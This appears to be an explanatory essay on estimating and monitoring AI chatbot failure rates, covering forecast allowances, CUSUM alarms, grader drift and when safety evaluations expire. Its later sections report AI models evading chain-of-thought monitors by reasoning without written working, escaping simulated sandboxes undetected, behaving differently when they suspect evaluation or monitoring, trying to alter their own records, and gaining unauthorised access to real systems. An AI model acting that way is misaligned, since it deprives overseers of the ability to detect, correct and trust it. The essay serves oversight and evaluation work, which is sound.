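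Reasonable assumptions lead to very different factors, so the developer should choose the factor before seeing the test result. Srivastava and Sah argue that an organisation should set its decision threshold in advance, according to how much is at stake, and the same rule should apply to the allowance. Suppose the example's developer will release the chatbot only if the upper limit is below 50 failures per 100,000. A factor of 4.4 gives an upper limit of 44, which permits the release, while a factor of 9.7 gives 97, which does not. A developer who chose the factor after seeing the test result could pick one that permits the release.

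Having outside experts challenge the allowance would help too. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers might argue that an advanced system is safe, recommends that regulators also commission a "risk case" from independent experts who argue that it isn't. When reviewing the allowance, those experts could look for evidence that drift accumulates, or propose a scenario that the developer left out.

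### What transfers from manufacturing

Capability indices separate short-term variation (in Cpk) from long-term variation (in Ppk). A developer can likewise separate the sampling error of a single test from the spread of failure rates across weeks and versions. Williams and colleagues found that a typical behaviour varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so the long-term figure should include both kinds of variation.

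Publishing both figures would show readers how much of the uncertainty a larger test could remove. For the example, a developer might report a rate of 10 per 100,000, with 95 percent limits of 4.8 and 18.4 under test conditions, and an upper limit of 97 after four updates similar to past ones. The developer would list the scenarios of 35 and 55 separately, with the changes in use that would produce them.

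The requirement of statistical control also carries over, in a weaker form. A chatbot's failure rate need not stay constant for the estimated allowance to work, but the size of its changes must be reasonably stable. If past updates typically changed the rate by a factor of 1.5, an allowance based on that factor requires the next four updates to come from a similar kind of development. A new training method, or the ability to act on a user's computer, would break that condition, as a new machine would in a factory.

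Neither Motorola's constant nor the normal curve for individual parts carries over to AI failure rates. The constant was unreliable even in manufacturing, where Stevenson found larger shifts in more than a third of the series from a single company. The normal curve does not carry over because most failure categories have no underlying measurement. The log-scale calculation also uses a normal curve, but for the size of past changes, which a developer can compare with the record. The comparison with calculator hacking is one such check, and the curve fit poorly.

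The largest difference is that a supplier approved to make an output shaft keeps making the same shaft, while chatbot developers change the design several times a year and keep the name. The supplier's customer would treat a redesigned shaft as a new part that needs a new trial. An allowance of 9.7 is in effect a margin for four products that did not exist at the time of the test, so testing each one before its release would remove much of the need for the allowance.

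## When should monitoring replace the original forecast?

Testing each new version before release removes most of the allowance for updates. Monitoring, or grading a sample of real responses throughout the deployment, removes more of it because each forecast only has to hold until the next measurement. In the earlier calculation, the example chatbot's failure rate after four updates could be as much as 9.7 times the test result. If the developer grades 100,000 real turns after the fourth update and finds 10 failures, only sampling error remains, and the failure rate for that week could be as much as about 1.7 times the measured rate.

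Monitoring can match the precision of the original forecast within hours of release. On the logarithmic scale, the pre-release figure has a standard deviation of about 0.68 as a forecast for the first day, combining sampling error (0.32) with forecast error (0.60). About 22,000 graded turns of real use would give a similarly precise estimate, and the example chatbot produces that many turns in two hours. Weekend conversations differ from weekday ones, however, so monitoring should cover at least a full week before it replaces the forecast. After that, the original forecast deserves little weight if the failure is as common as in this example, graders can recognise it, and each occurrence does limited harm. If any of these conditions is not met, monitoring is a much weaker substitute.

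### Detecting a doubling

Suppose the developer grades 100,000 fresh turns each week and raises an alarm if 16 or more are failures. If the rate is still 10 per 100,000, the count follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 10, and it reaches 16 about 5 percent of the time. If the rate has doubled, the average is 20 and the alarm sounds 84 percent of the time. If the rate has risen by half, to 15 per 100,000, the alarm sounds only 43 percent of the time.

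For a behaviour that occurs once per 100,000 turns, the same test needs a million turns, because its power depends on the expected number of failures. With 100,000 turns, an alarm triggered by four failures would detect a doubling of the failure rate 14 percent of the time.

These figures treat the baseline of 10 as exact, but the developer estimated it from 10 failures, and the true rate could have been 15 all along. In that case the alarm would sound in 43 percent of weeks with no change in the rate. To conclude that the rate has risen since the original test, the developer has to compare the two counts. If the first count is 10, the second must be at least 20 for the increase to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even if the true rate doubled from 10 to 20, the second count would be that high only 53 percent of the time. The developer can address this by using the first weeks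 of deployment to build a larger baseline.

The baseline also has to be fairly steady, which is a weaker form of the statistical control that manufacturers require. ChatGPT's measured failure rates varied from week to week. If the example chatbot's true rate varies by about 30 percent around its average, the share of false alarms rises from 5 to 11 percent.

### Repeated tests and small rises

A 5 percent risk of a false alarm is tolerable for a single test but not for one repeated every week. Over 12 monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45 percent, and over 52 weekly tests it is 93 percent. People who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Raising the threshold to 20 failures cuts false alarms to one in 290 tests, but the developer then takes eight weeks on average to notice a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 15 per 100,000.

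The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories use to detect small shifts, also works for a chatbot. The developer keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each failure adds 1 to the score, each graded turn subtracts a small amount *k*, and the score never goes below zero:

*S* = max(0, *S*_previous + failure − *k*)

To detect a rise from a rate *r*₀ to a rate *r*₁, the standard choice is *k* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/log(*r*₁/*r*₀). For a rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000, this gives 12.3 per 100,000. At the old rate, the score gains 10 and loses 12.3 in a typical week, so it stays near zero. At the new rate, it gains 15 and climbs by about 2.7 a week. The illustration below sounds the alarm when the score reaches 14, and assumes 100,000 graded turns a week:

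| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 15 | Average time to detect a rise to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 failures in one week | 21 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 20 failures in one week | 290 weeks | 8.0 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| CUSUM score of 14 | about 350 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 1.8 weeks |

The CUSUM detects the smaller rise almost twice as fast as the rule of 20 failures, with slightly fewer false alarms. The rule of 16 failures is even faster, but it would raise a false alarm in about two or three weeks of each year. A developer can reasonably use the rule of 16 if checking an alarm takes an afternoon, but should avoid it if every alarm means withdrawing the product.

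### Failures before the alarm

The chatbot handles about 1.9 million turns a week, so graders who check 100,000 of them see about one failure in 19. If the failure rate doubles, the CUSUM takes 1.8 weeks to raise an alarm. By then there have been about 670 failures, 340 more than there would have been at the old rate. A smaller rise, to 15 per 100,000, takes longer to detect and causes about 430 extra failures. The developer then needs time to find the cause and reverse it.

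Grading a larger share of turns proportionally reduces the number of turns and failures before detection. If the developer graded every turn, the CUSUM would detect a doubling after about 175,000 turns, which would take 15 hours and include 35 failures. False alarms would come about three times a year because the CUSUM would process 19 times as many turns, so the developer would have to raise the threshold somewhat.

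No amount of grading brings the number of failures to zero. The doubling test requires ten expected cases. For a catastrophe with a probability of one in 100 million per turn, that would take a billion turns, or ten years of the chatbot's traffic, and about ten catastrophes would be expected in that time. Even an alarm that sounds at the first case would be too late to prevent that case.

A developer can sometimes monitor a more common precursor instead. In the earlier example, a filter caught 90 of the model's 100 unsafe responses. Counting all 100 gives ten times as many events as counting only the 10 that reached users, so a doubling in the rate of unsafe responses the model writes would show up in 10,000 turns instead of 100,000. This works only if the precursor and the harm rise together. If the filter deteriorates, more unsafe responses reach users while the count before filtering stays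 level. For a harm that must not happen even once, the developer still has to rely on blocking the action or withholding the necessary access, and on evidence gathered before release.

### When the measuring instrument drifts

An observed failure rate depends on the grader as well as on the model. If false accusations are negligible, then

observed rate = true rate × share of failures that the grader recognises

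Suppose the true failure rate is 12.5 per 100,000 and the grader recognises 80 percent of failures, so the observed rate is 10 per 100,000. An update then doubles the true rate to 25 but makes failures harder to recognise, and the grader finds only 40 percent of them. The observed rate is still 10, so neither a weekly threshold nor a CUSUM will detect the change. Conversely, if a better grader raised recognition from 40 to 80 percent, failures would appear to double even if the true rate stayed the same. Whenever developers change the grader, they should run both versions on the same turns so that they can convert the old series to the new scale.

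To check whether the grader has become worse at recognising failures, the developer could mix 200 known failures into each week's sample and count how many the grader finds. A fall from 160 to 80 would reveal the decline, but only if the planted failures resemble the ones the current model produces. Failures collected from an older model may stay easy to recognise while the current model's failures become harder.

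Recent evidence suggests that some kinds of failure are getting harder to recognize. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving. Monitors are often language models themselves, and they review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued for reading the chain of thought because long sequences of reasoning have to pass through the written text. Severe harms seemed to require such reasoning, so a model planning one would probably have to write down some of the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* supported this argument with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, in which monitoring improved as models reasoned for longer.

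Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

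In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model, identified only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32 percent. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the task, so about 16 percent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

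These figures are good evidence against assuming that a monitor will catch the same share of failures in a new model as it did in an earlier one. If a developer kept using a detection rate measured on an earlier model, the monitored failure rate could look stable while undetected failures became more common. The figures don't estimate how often the released Mythos 5.2 would escape, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off and told it to escape.

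Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told about a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have acknowledged that recent models are harder to monitor. Some OpenAI agents tried to alter their own records, though their reasoning openly showed this. METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

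AISI had predicted some of this in May, when *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigation might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

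The effect of less readable reasoning on the example chatbot's measured failure rate depends on which failures the developer counts. A grader can recognise harassment or graphic violence from the response alone, so the reasoning hardly matters there. But graders often need the chain of thought to recognise concealed uncertainty, as Sheahan and Carroll found. A developer should therefore be more suspicious of a stable rate of deception than of a stable rate of hate speech.

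### Incidents found late

Investigations find some failures that routine grading misses, and the number found depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

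Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, in which a model also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

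A chart of incidents by discovery date would have put the January case in August, and anyone monitoring it might have looked for a cause in the summer's models. Counting incidents by the date they happened avoids that mistake, but it makes the count for recent months provisional. If finding an incident can take up to seven months, the absence of known incidents in the last three months is only weak evidence of safety.

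The choice of denominator matters even more here than in ordinary testing. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave the model no route to the internet. The first rate is more relevant for predicting what happens when a model does have such a route.

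### Rules that end an evaluation's validity

An alarm detects some of the changes that make an old evaluation unreliable. A rule can also require new evidence as soon as a known change occurs, before failures accumulate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states the general principle for robots that nobody should presume evidence from one configuration or set of tasks still holds after a material change. It lists changes in software, tools, calibration, human behaviour and the scope of the work. Rules differ mainly in which of these changes they cover.

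The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so whether they already apply to a particular product depends on the dates now in force.

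The trigger applies to changes in the system, so it does not cover a failure rate that rises because users shift from ordinary chat to agentic work. For such cases the Act relies on post-market monitoring, under which providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system under the Act, although the company behind its model may have separate duties.

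The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device's software in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests and acceptance criteria each one must pass, and the effects on benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a significant change outside the plan generally still needs one.

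A chatbot developer could adopt the same approach voluntarily. Its plan might allow a new version of the safety filter to go live if the filter lets through no more than 15 failures in 100,000 fresh turns, and require a full evaluation for new model weights or a new tool. The advantage is that the developer sets the criteria before seeing the results, but the plan covers only harms the developer foresaw. OpenAI could have followed such a plan for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and still released the update, because none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

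Companies that sign the voluntary EU code agree to update their report on each of their most advanced models when they have grounds to believe that changes have undermined the model's safety case. For their most capable models, they also agree to update the report at least every six months in most cases. The fixed deadline is useful because it doesn't depend on somebody noticing a change.

Anthropic has moved towards regular assessments of the whole company, with risk reports in February and August 2026, the second with a coverage date of 15 July. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) considers periodic assessment of a company much more promising for misalignment risks than a review of one model at its public release. One reason is that staff may use a powerful model internally long before the public can. Earlier, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage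 Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Extending an assessment this way saves work while new models resemble the old ones, but it requires someone to judge when they no longer do.

A trigger also has to lead to action. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not show that risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a developer may respond to an expired evaluation by writing a new report while keeping the model in use.

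### A low-risk finding that depends on limited capability

Evaluators may conclude that a model is safe because it would not cause a catastrophe or because it could not, and how long the conclusion holds depends on which reason they relied on. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model attempts something catastrophic during a year, and that 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. The risk of catastrophe that year is 1 in 100,000. If the model's successor is equally likely to make an attempt, but 1 in 10 attempts would succeed, the risk rises a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000. The developer could still see no catastrophes with either model.

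Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, as low. Its first argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues from experience with earlier models. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

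In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

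METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the finding covers only the models of July 2026 and later models that are no more capable. It does not extend to a more capable successor, because the evidence on safeguards and alignment was too weak to support the conclusion on its own. METR published the review 97 days after the report's coverage date, and AISI published its results on Mythos 5.2 another 43 days later.

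Such a finding could be set to expire at a measured level of capability instead of on a date, but METR's experience shows that this has become hard to do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on trends and information from Anthropic.

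The same difficulty affected a threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning that AI systems were automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its rating of that risk as very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A threshold cannot reliably mark when an evaluation expires if, four months later, outside reviewers can say only that it has plausibly been crossed.

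*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. A developer whose safety case rests on limited capability should therefore give that case a short, fixed expiry date, and withdraw it earlier if a more capable model enters use inside or outside the company.
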